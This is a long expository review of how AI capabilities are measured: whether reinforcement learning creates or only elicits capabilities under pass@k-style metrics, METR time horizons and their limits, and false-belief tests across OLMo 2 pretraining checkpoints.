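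- **Finishing:** the trained model more often answers before it reaches the length limit.
- **Reliability:** it is more often right when it finishes.
- **Reach:** it solves problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong eight times. Yang subtracts the same thing in reverse, for problems that only the starting model solves.

Finishing made up 82% of the change when the limits were tight, but most of the gain was reliability when the starting model had enough room to finish. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

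The subtraction is important because a model often fails all eight attempts at a problem it can sometimes solve. On the physics problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens, only the trained model succeeded in 392 cases and only the starting model in 457. Someone who counted only the 392 would have reported a large expansion.

Yang also gave the starting models 56 more attempts at each of 121 problems that only the trained models had solved, and the starting models solved 87. Yang then resampled or read the solutions to the remaining 34 problems and to 23 others, and judged that 5 of the 144 apparent gains were real.

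This result depends partly on how Yang defines reach. If a starting model never solved a problem but hit the length limit on even one of its eight attempts, Yang doesn't count the problem towards reach. Between a tenth and a third of the total gain comes from such problems. Counting them would raise reach to 6.7 points for one of the models Yang checked, but wouldn't raise it above two points for any of the others. The main finding would still hold for most models.

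### Small skills that compound

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can create new capabilities just by making existing skills more reliable. Every step of a solution has to be right, so if errors are independent, the chance of solving a problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model with a 30% chance of getting each step right solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time. If training raises that chance to 70%, the model solves it 17% of the time.

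They tested the idea on four artificial algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't rely on memorised facts. They trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five. Some problems that had looked impossible became solvable. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues call a model incapable of solving a problem if it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time, and capable if it succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, or one attempt in eight on average. The lower threshold is 3/128, because a model that fails 128 times out of 128 probably has a true success rate below that. By these definitions, a model gains a capability when its success rate rises from 0.24% to 17%.

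It doesn't by Yue and colleagues' standard. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so Yue and colleagues would probably find that the base model could already solve the problem. The two groups could agree on every success rate before and after training and still disagree about whether training had created a capability.

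Compounding can't fully explain how models learn to combine steps. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving every digit one place to the left, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, so on Wang and colleagues' account they should also have been good at performing two to four in a row. But none of them solved any of 150 mixed problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Choosing the next operation and passing on the result evidently took a further skill.

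Testing the steps separately can also underestimate a model. Qu trained other versions on only one of the operations and then on 300 mixed examples. These sometimes used the other operation correctly in a complete solution but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone.

### Tool use and PASS@(k,T)

Training might give a model that can search for information something that repeated attempts can't replace. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model must first find out who the director is and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts won't help much.

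Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure two budgets together. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction with the environment. For n sampled attempts, of which c_T succeed, the estimate is

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

If T is zero, the agent has no tools and the measure is the same as ordinary pass@k. They use it to define three terms:

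- **Capability boundary:** the set of problems that an agent would solve at least once with unlimited attempts of up to T rounds each.
- **Capability expansion:** the trained agent's boundary includes at least one problem that the base agent's doesn't.
- **Efficiency improvement:** both agents can solve a problem, but the trained agent has the higher PASS@(1,T).

The base agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a tool for searching ten short passages. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning on 200 questions, with a reward only for the right answer. Another copy learned to imitate worked solutions to the same questions. Neither copy was trained on mathematics.

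The test had 100 problems in each of three categories. Comparison questions need two searches that don't depend on each other. Bridge questions need two searches in sequence, as in the example of the film director. The mathematics problems allowed no searching and served as a control. Zhai and colleagues gave each agent 64 attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once, with up to five rounds per attempt for the search questions:

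| Category | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement | Gained by reinforcement | Lost by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the base agent did slightly better with one attempt (36.3% against 33.5%). The reinforcement-trained agent moved ahead at about four attempts and led by four percentage points at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite, that the base model caught up as attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enabled the agent to solve problems that the base agent couldn't solve with any number of attempts.

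#### Are five problems enough?

Their data can't support a claim that strong. A problem that the base agent solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, and one that it solves 4% of the time still has about a 7% chance. The problems left unsolved after 64 attempts therefore include many that the agent can solve.

Two identical agents would also appear to gain and lose the ability to solve some problems. If both solve a problem 1% of the time, there is about a 25% chance that only the first solves it in 64 attempts, and the same chance that only the second does. With a dozen such problems, we would expect three apparent gains and three apparent losses. In mathematics, which the agents hadn't trained on, there were exactly three of each.

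The imitation-trained agent gives even clearer reason for caution, because it solved five more mathematics problems than the base agent after training only on search questions. The main conclusion rests on a smaller net gain of four bridge questions. If the gain in mathematics is noise or a side effect, the gain on bridge questions could be too.

If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen about 22% of the time. A checkpoint from 150 steps before the end of the same run solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base agent.

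Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Zhai and colleagues sampled new attempts for each limit on the number of rounds, and the reinforcement-trained agent solved more bridge questions than the base agent at every limit. The evidence that the two kinds of training had different effects is stronger. Only the reinforcement-trained agent solved nine of the bridge questions, and only the imitation-trained agent solved one. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

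The variety of the agents' attempts may also have contributed. The reinforcement-trained agent tried an average of 45.5 different search sequences per problem, compared with 40.1 for the base agent. More varied attempts can lower the success rate of a single attempt and still raise the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds. Sampling the base agent at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, might therefore produce the same pattern without further training. Zhai and colleagues used one temperature throughout and list testing this possibility among the most important remaining checks.

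The measured gain also depends on the number of rounds allowed. An agent may behave differently when it has more rounds available, and its success rate can fall. Zhai and colleagues' proof that PASS@(k,T) can't fall as T rises doesn't account for this, because it relies on the agent being able to leave extra rounds unused. On comparison questions, the base agent's success rate with one attempt fell from 31.6% with two rounds to 18.6% with five. It solved the most problems, 84, with a single round. If each agent had its best number of rounds, the gain on comparison questions would shrink from four problems to two.

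*KARL* (2026), which describes a Databricks system for searching company documents, raises the same problem with fewer attempts. Databricks left out of the training any questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. It reports that after reinforcement learning, the model solved 37.2% of these questions at least once, and concludes that the model's capabilities had expanded. But a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts. A natural control would be to give the base model another 16 attempts at the same questions and count how many it solves.

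### Why unlimited attempts can't mark the boundary

More attempts would reduce the noise, but unlimited attempts would make the definition useless, because almost any model would count as able to solve any problem. A language model ordinarily gives every token a probability above zero. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each attempt has some probability p > 0 of being correct. The probability of at least one correct solution in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, therefore approaches 1 as k grows.

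By Zhai and colleagues' definition, then, every such model can solve every problem that has a written solution short enough for it to produce. Capability expansion is impossible, because none of these problems lies outside the base model's boundary. Even Harding and Sharadin's program that picks every token at random would count as able to solve them all.

Some sampling methods, such as the common top-p sampling, rule out unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens that together have, say, 95% of the probability, so some solutions have a probability of exactly zero. But the boundary between what a model can and cannot solve then depends on that percentage, and raising it would give the model new capabilities without changing its weights.

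The same problem affects a theoretical result that people cite against reinforcement learning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the standard method can't produce any output to which the base model gave zero probability. This is true, but it rules out almost nothing if the base model gave every output some probability.

Zhai and colleagues' account of how their agent improved also conflicts with their definition of expansion. They say training "reweighted" strategies the base agent already had and added few new ones. When they measured how likely the base agent was to write the trained agent's successful solutions, they found an average probability per token of about one half for the search queries and about one third for the reasoning. If the base agent could already produce these solutions, then by their definition its boundary already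 included the problems they solve.

### Accessible support

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within finite budgets for sampling, search and training, rather than with unlimited attempts. Training elicits a capability when it makes behaviours within this set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set.

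Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses but penalises the model for moving away from the base model. The best trade-off between the two has an exact solution:

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here p₀ is the probability that the base model gives response y to problem x, and q is its probability after training. R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

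Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.2, the odds of a right answer increase by a factor of 148, so its probability rises to 60%. With β at 0.1, it rises to over 99%. A small change in the penalty can therefore make a skill seem to appear suddenly. But if the probability of a right answer starts at one in a trillion, setting β to 0.1 raises it only to about one in 45 million.

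The formula describes the best possible outcome, which training may never reach. The model learns only from the responses it samples. If it makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, the chance that any of them earns a reward is only about 8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about harder problems. If every attempt fails, there is no successful solution to reinforce, so training needs outside help, such as a series of easier problems.

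Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** the base model already behaves as wanted most of the time, and the training examples show the same behaviour. Training makes it more consistent. Much training in following instructions and using a particular format is like this.
- **Tail reweighting:** the base model rarely succeeds on one attempt but does succeed if it has many. Rewards make these rare successes common.
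- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** success requires a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes. Training needs something more, such as a search procedure, rewards for partial progress or information from tools.
- **Unsupported:** the base model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so training has nothing to work with until it receives new information.

They regard the first two as elicitation. They also argue that the type of training doesn't determine which regime applies. Imitation can create a capability if the examples contain solutions the model could not have found, and reinforcement learning often only elicits one the model already has.

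This is a better definition than one based on unlimited attempts, but the line between tail reweighting and barrier-crossing discovery depends on the budget. Wang and colleagues' five-step problem, with its success rate of 0.24%, is in the tail with a budget of 1,024 attempts but will probably look like a barrier with 64. If a model gives every string some probability, the unsupported regime is, strictly speaking, empty. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the model, the sampling method, the way of judging success and the budget, and they don't offer a single way to measure it.

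### Is any budget principled?

Researchers have mostly chosen the number of attempts for convenience. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) measures "the expansion of a model's reasoning capability" with eight attempts, and cites the compute required as the reason for not using more. *KARL* uses 16 attempts, Zhai and colleagues and Du and colleagues use 64, Wang and colleagues use 128, and Yue and colleagues use up to 1,024. All use the results to say what a base model can or can't do.

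For explaining where a capability came from, the most defensible budget is the number of attempts the model makes during training, because that number determines whether reinforcement learning ever has a success to reward. In Qu's experiment, for example, all three models knew both operations, but none had solved a mixed test problem in 64 attempts. After the same reinforcement learning, two still solved none, but the third, a Gemma model, solved 48% of the test problems on the first attempt, averaged over three runs.

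Qu then looked at the training problems and found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough for training to build on. All three models had looked the same on the test because it measured success on the wrong problems.

By this standard, Zhai and colleagues' choice of 64 is reasonable, because their agent made 80 attempts at each training question, eight on each of ten passes. But a longer training run would make more attempts, so the base model could count as "already" able to do more things if someone planned to train it for longer. Qu also admits having no principled way to set the success threshold, and argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities has no answer until one specifies what the base model can do.

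A model's score depends on how long its answers can be, as well as on how many attempts it gets. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that allowing longer answers changed pass@64 by more than fifty points. Comparing two models with the same number of attempts may therefore measure which one writes more concisely.

The right sampling budget depends on the purpose. Someone who will read only one answer should care about pass@1, while an engineer with a program that can check answers may be able to use 1,000 attempts. Since no single budget suits everyone, it is better to report each problem's estimated success rate before and after training, with its uncertainty. No successes in 64 attempts means that the true rate is probably below 4.7%, which is much more informative than saying the model can't solve the problem. If researchers want to count newly solved problems, they should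 resample both the gains and the losses, as Yang did.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed one of these numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

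Language models sometimes reach the right answer by luck, although they don't guess entirely at random. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz et al., 2022) examined right answers that had appeared only once among many samples. It judged 44% of the solutions fully correct, 16% correct but with skipped steps, and 16% correctly reasoned apart from a minor mistake. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) looked for solutions in which the right answer became likely only near the end, a sign of guessing, and found that such solutions could greatly inflate pass@k on the 2025 AIME.

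Lucky answers shouldn't count as evidence of mathematical reasoning, for the same reason that the conditional analysis of ability excludes coincidental successes. They matter most at large k, where base models catch up with trained ones. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in some of the base models' successful solutions.

Wen and colleagues replied to them with a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). An attempt counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If D of n attempts meet both conditions, then

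CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − D, k) / C(n, k)

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Suppose a base model gets the right answer in 5 of 64 attempts, but only by guessing. Its pass@64 is 1 and its CoT-Pass@64 is 0. If training then teaches it to solve the problem properly, pass@64 stays at 1, so only CoT-Pass@64 shows the new capability.

Deciding which reasoning is correct is difficult, and Wen and colleagues used another language model to do it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* tested this approach by putting errors into the reasoning and the final answers separately. With two of the judging models, scores collapsed when the final answer was wrong but recovered when the same wrong answer was carried through the reasoning. These judges' scores seem to depend partly on whether the reasoning and the answer agree, not only on whether the reasoning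 is sound.

People would also have to decide how much error to allow. A solution with one harmless slip might show the ability, while a correct solution that skips the hard step might not. In Lewkowycz and colleagues' sample, 44% of those rare successes count if the solution must be fully correct, and 76% count if skipped steps and minor mistakes are acceptable.

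## Completing long tasks

Most of the problems in those studies have a single short answer. Developers also want models to finish work that takes a person hours or days, such as finding a bug in a large program, fixing it and checking the fix. Researchers call this long-horizon ability. One widely quoted number measures it, but that number depends on several skills, and a model could have acquired each from a different part of its training.

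### How METR builds a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They estimate it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. One takes three seconds: picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another takes eight hours: making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.
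2. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without human timings, researchers estimated the length.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. A program called a scaffold let the model run commands.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts success from the length of the task:

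   P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model gives values for h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the predicted probability is one half, so h is the time horizon.

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Over that period the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

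The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on all its attempts at a task or failed on all of them, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. To a large extent, then, a model with a 27-hour horizon can do some 27-hour tasks reliably and can't do others at all, rather than having an even chance on each. The horizon doesn't identify which tasks the model can do.

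The two ends of the scale also measure different things. METR wrote 66 very short tasks to test models from before 2023, and each has only one step. GPT-2's two-second result therefore doesn't show whether it could carry out work that takes several steps.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its task suite as already nearly saturated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model failed too few tasks.

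Longer tasks would help, but people have to be timed on them first. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

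The method also needs a clear success or failure, which a lot of long work doesn't have. The November report added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model's horizon can change a lot without any change to its weights. On the revised suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 model from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The revision made progress look faster by shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The scaffold also affects the horizon. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old testing software and 78 minutes with the new. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different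 set of tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate.

Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Researchers should therefore settle on the tasks, timings and scaffold before saying when a model's horizon reached an hour.

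### What "long" can mean

A task can be long in at least four ways:

- it takes a person a long time;
- it has many steps;
- it requires a lot of context, meaning text the model has to read or keep available;
- its steps depend on each other, so that late ones use the results of early ones.

Labelling a thousand photographs takes a person hours and has a thousand steps, but one wrong label does no harm to the next. Finding one remark in a long novel requires a lot of context and very few steps. Keeping a running total of a thousand receipts needs little context at any moment, yet every total depends on the one before. (Search depth is different again. The Sokoban corridors had long solutions, but the right next move was always obvious.)

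METR's scale uses the first meaning, and the time a task takes a human depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon based on contractors' times could therefore be a few minutes for someone who knows the code.

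This may explain part of a large gap between METR's figures and companies' own data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so these problems don't fully explain the gap.

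The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship between the two to be nonlinear, and found that difficulty for models hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 late in training, a researcher might look for a dramatic cause when the model had improved only modestly.

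### Small errors over many steps

The simplest model of a long task treats its steps like the digits of a sum: with independent errors and an accuracy of p per step, an agent gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. The number of steps at which success is 50% is therefore

n = log 0.5 / log p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
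| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A horizon can therefore grow exponentially while per-step accuracy improves by fractions of a percentage point.

This model ignores error recovery. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% accuracy and 90% of errors repaired, this rate is 0.1% and the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing. Two training runs could therefore produce the same horizon, one by making the agent more accurate and the other by teaching it to check its work.

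Checking can also do harm, since *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that prompting a model to reconsider can make it change correct answers to wrong ones. If the agent in this example also spoils one correct step in a hundred, its effective error rate rises to about 1.1% and its 50% point drops to 63 steps, which is worse than if it had not checked at all. Researchers who want to measure recovery need to count the spoiled steps as well as the repaired ones.

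How much recovery from mistakes matters depends on the task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. One difference is that very few of METR's tasks carry a penalty for mistakes. An agent that often goes wrong but tries again can do well on tasks without penalties, but might do badly where a mistake deletes a file or sends an email.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

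An agent may fail a long task by choosing a bad plan or by carrying out a good one badly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied the second problem alone by giving models the plan and the facts they needed. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the prompt contained some of the words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

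Many models were almost perfect on the first turn and then got worse, even though each turn was as easy as the last. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller models that started equally accurate. A single-step test would not have shown this difference.

To check whether the growing amount of text caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain more mistakes or none. Long records reduced accuracy somewhat on their own, but models that answered without written reasoning also made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were much less affected, and their accuracy at the hundredth turn stayed fairly stable.

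This result contradicts the simplest model, which assumes that errors are independent. But the effect can't change the odds of a perfect run, because it begins only after the first error. It matters for tasks in which an agent can still recover from a mistake, since those are where it most needs to be accurate afterwards.

Pretraining may cause the effect. In ordinary text, a passage full of mistakes probably continues with more mistakes, so a model that predicts text well should learn to predict them. The cause of the resistance to the effect is less clear. Reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to aim for the right answer whatever came before, or working out each turn afresh may be enough to produce the resistance. The same Qwen3 weights can answer with or without written reasoning, so testing both modes at each checkpoint would help to separate a change in the model from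 a change in background conditions.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR's data contain no steps to count, only human minutes. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed treating minutes much like steps. If a long task is a chain of smaller ones and failing any of them fails the whole, an agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate would then have a half-life, like a radioactive substance:

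P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is again the 50% horizon. This predicts an 80% horizon of 0.32h, or about a third of h, and a 99% horizon of about h/69.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data well, with only one number to estimate for each model. But Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while the curve predicts three times shorter. The hypothesis also predicts that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the paper's estimate for those tasks is 35%.

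In both cases, success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply. In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. One possible reason is that an agent that gets through the first hour without failing has understood the problem.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of two hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. The risk of failure is constant within each task, yet average success falls by 28% over the first ten minutes of length and by only 6% between 120 and 130 minutes. By then the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all its successes are on easy ones. OpenAI's tasks do vary in this way. Its agents succeeded 79% of the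 time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

Repeated attempts can help to separate the two explanations. For a task with a constant failure rate λ, the chance of success is e^(−λt), and the chance that two independent attempts both succeed is e^(−2λt). That is also the chance of completing one task twice as long with the same failure rate. So if S(t) is the average success rate at length t, a constant risk implies

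P(both attempts succeed at length t) = S(2t)

This holds no matter how much the tasks differ, as long as the mix of easy and hard ones is the same at every length. If the risk declined during a task, double successes would be rarer than S(2t), because starting again repeats the risky early part. If the risk rose, double successes would be more common than S(2t).

Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear sign of a declining risk in any model. For five leading models in the original data, the results suggested a rising risk. The evidence is weaker in the revised data, where this sign of rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with human timings. Risk would also falsely appear to rise if attempts shared some hidden cause of success. A long task may not be a short one continued, and its difficulty for a model might grow faster than the time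 a person needs. Zhao concludes that settling the matter requires testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

### What training could have changed

A model could reach a longer horizon by being more accurate on each step, recovering better from errors, keeping better track of what has already happened, or planning better. The best direct evidence about which of these improved comes from failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1, a later model that OpenAI trained to reason. In 12 of its attempts, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in two. Bad plans or choices of tool accounted for four of GPT-4's failures and six of o1's. Giving up too early accounted for eight of GPT-4's and 16 of o1's.

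This suggests that recovery improved more than planning did. But o1's failures came from harder tasks, so the two sets of failures aren't directly comparable. The two models also differ in many ways besides the training in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped o1 stop repeating itself.

The timing of progress also offers evidence about training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster gains on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. It found no acceleration on a benchmark that didn't suit such training, though it had little earlier data for comparison. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also attributes the faster growth in time horizons to spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a large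 share of the total. In November 2026, METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet arrived. Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the faster growth, but developers also changed their models' size, data and tools over the same period.

A model's horizon can lengthen without a general improvement in any of the four skills. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had only about 14 tasks lasting roughly one and a half to three and a half hours, and that many were cybersecurity contests. A developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, but the real improvement would be in cybersecurity.

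METR's estimates compare finished models, and OpenAI's monthly figures cover whatever agents its staff were using at the time. Neither follows one model through its training or changes one part of the training while holding the rest fixed. To trace a longer horizon to its source, researchers would need checkpoints from before and after a training stage, tested on the same tasks with the same scaffold. They would also have to measure the skills separately, which Sinha and colleagues' approach of supplying part of the solution makes possible:

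| Skill | How to test it at each checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Step accuracy | Start the model from a correct partial solution and score only the next step |
| Error recovery | Insert a mistake and see whether the model repairs it |
| State tracking | Supply an accurate summary of progress and measure the improvement |
| Planning | Supply a good plan and measure the improvement |

Even these tests might not fully separate the contributions of planning and execution. Suppose an early checkpoint makes a good plan half the time and carries out a good plan successfully half the time, so it completes 25% of tasks. A later checkpoint always does both and completes every task. Better planning alone would have added 25 percentage points, and so would better execution alone. The other 25 points of the rise depend on having both, so a researcher could explain the whole rise and still have no single answer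 to how much of it came from planning.

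## Reasoning about other people's beliefs and situations

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want and to use this to predict what they will do. Psychologists had tests for it long before anyone looked for it in language models. Researchers have tried to find out when language models acquire it and which training text it comes from, but they have used different tests for the two questions.

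### The false-belief task

The best-known test comes from the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who told children a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is out, she moves it to a green one. The children were then asked where Maxi would look for it when he came home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because he doesn't know the chocolate has moved. None of the three- and four-year-olds gave this answer, but 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

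A language model can get the right answer without representing Maxi's belief. The story is famous, so the model may have memorised it or learned a shortcut, such as naming the place where the object started. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as losing track of the chocolate or favouring whichever cupboard the text mentioned last.

A true-belief version of the story helps separate these possibilities. If Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, he should look in the green cupboard. A model that always names the original place will pass the false-belief version and fail this one.

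### Belief scores during OLMo 2's pretraining

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested models on 192 short passages that Trott and colleagues had written in 2023. In one, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. There are 12 such stories, each in 16 versions that differ in:

- whether David sees Marta move the wine;
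- whether the passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the";
- which place the passage mentions first, and which it mentions last.

A model's answer is whichever of the two places it assigns the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers searched the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier family of Ai2 models, and found no copies of the passages, though the data probably contains other stories of the same type.

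They then tested checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining. For comparison, they gave the 7-billion-parameter model a grammar test covering 67 features of English. It scored above 80% on the grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but its belief scores did not stay above chance until at least 300 billion. The belief scores were erratic, and on the false-belief passages they got worse during training.

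These two dates use very different thresholds. At the end of pretraining, the 7-billion-weight model got 57% of the belief passages right, so it would never have passed an 80% threshold. The 57% is itself misleading because it combines 84% on the true-belief passages with 30% on the false-belief ones. The model finished pretraining well below chance on false beliefs, so the 300-billion-token date can't be when it learned to handle them.

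### The effect of "thinks"

The wording of the last sentence matters a great deal. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' accuracy figures show how often each OLMo 2 model named the original place (the garage, in David's story) at the end of pretraining:

| Weights | "Goes to get", David didn't see | "Goes to get", David saw | "Thinks", David didn't see | "Thinks", David saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
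| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

A perfect model would name the garage 100% of the time when David didn't see the move and 0% of the time when he did. When the passage uses "thinks", the 13-billion-weight model gets 94% of the false-belief passages right, better than the 83% people got in Trott and colleagues' study. But it also names the garage 81% of the time when David saw the wine being moved, so what he saw changes its answers by only 13 percentage points.

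With "goes to get", the same model gets only 54% of the false-belief passages right, but its answers shift by 44 points depending on what David saw. When the true-belief passages are included, "goes to get" is the better wording for this model and for the largest one, although "thinks" seems to bring out the ability best when only the false-belief passages are scored.

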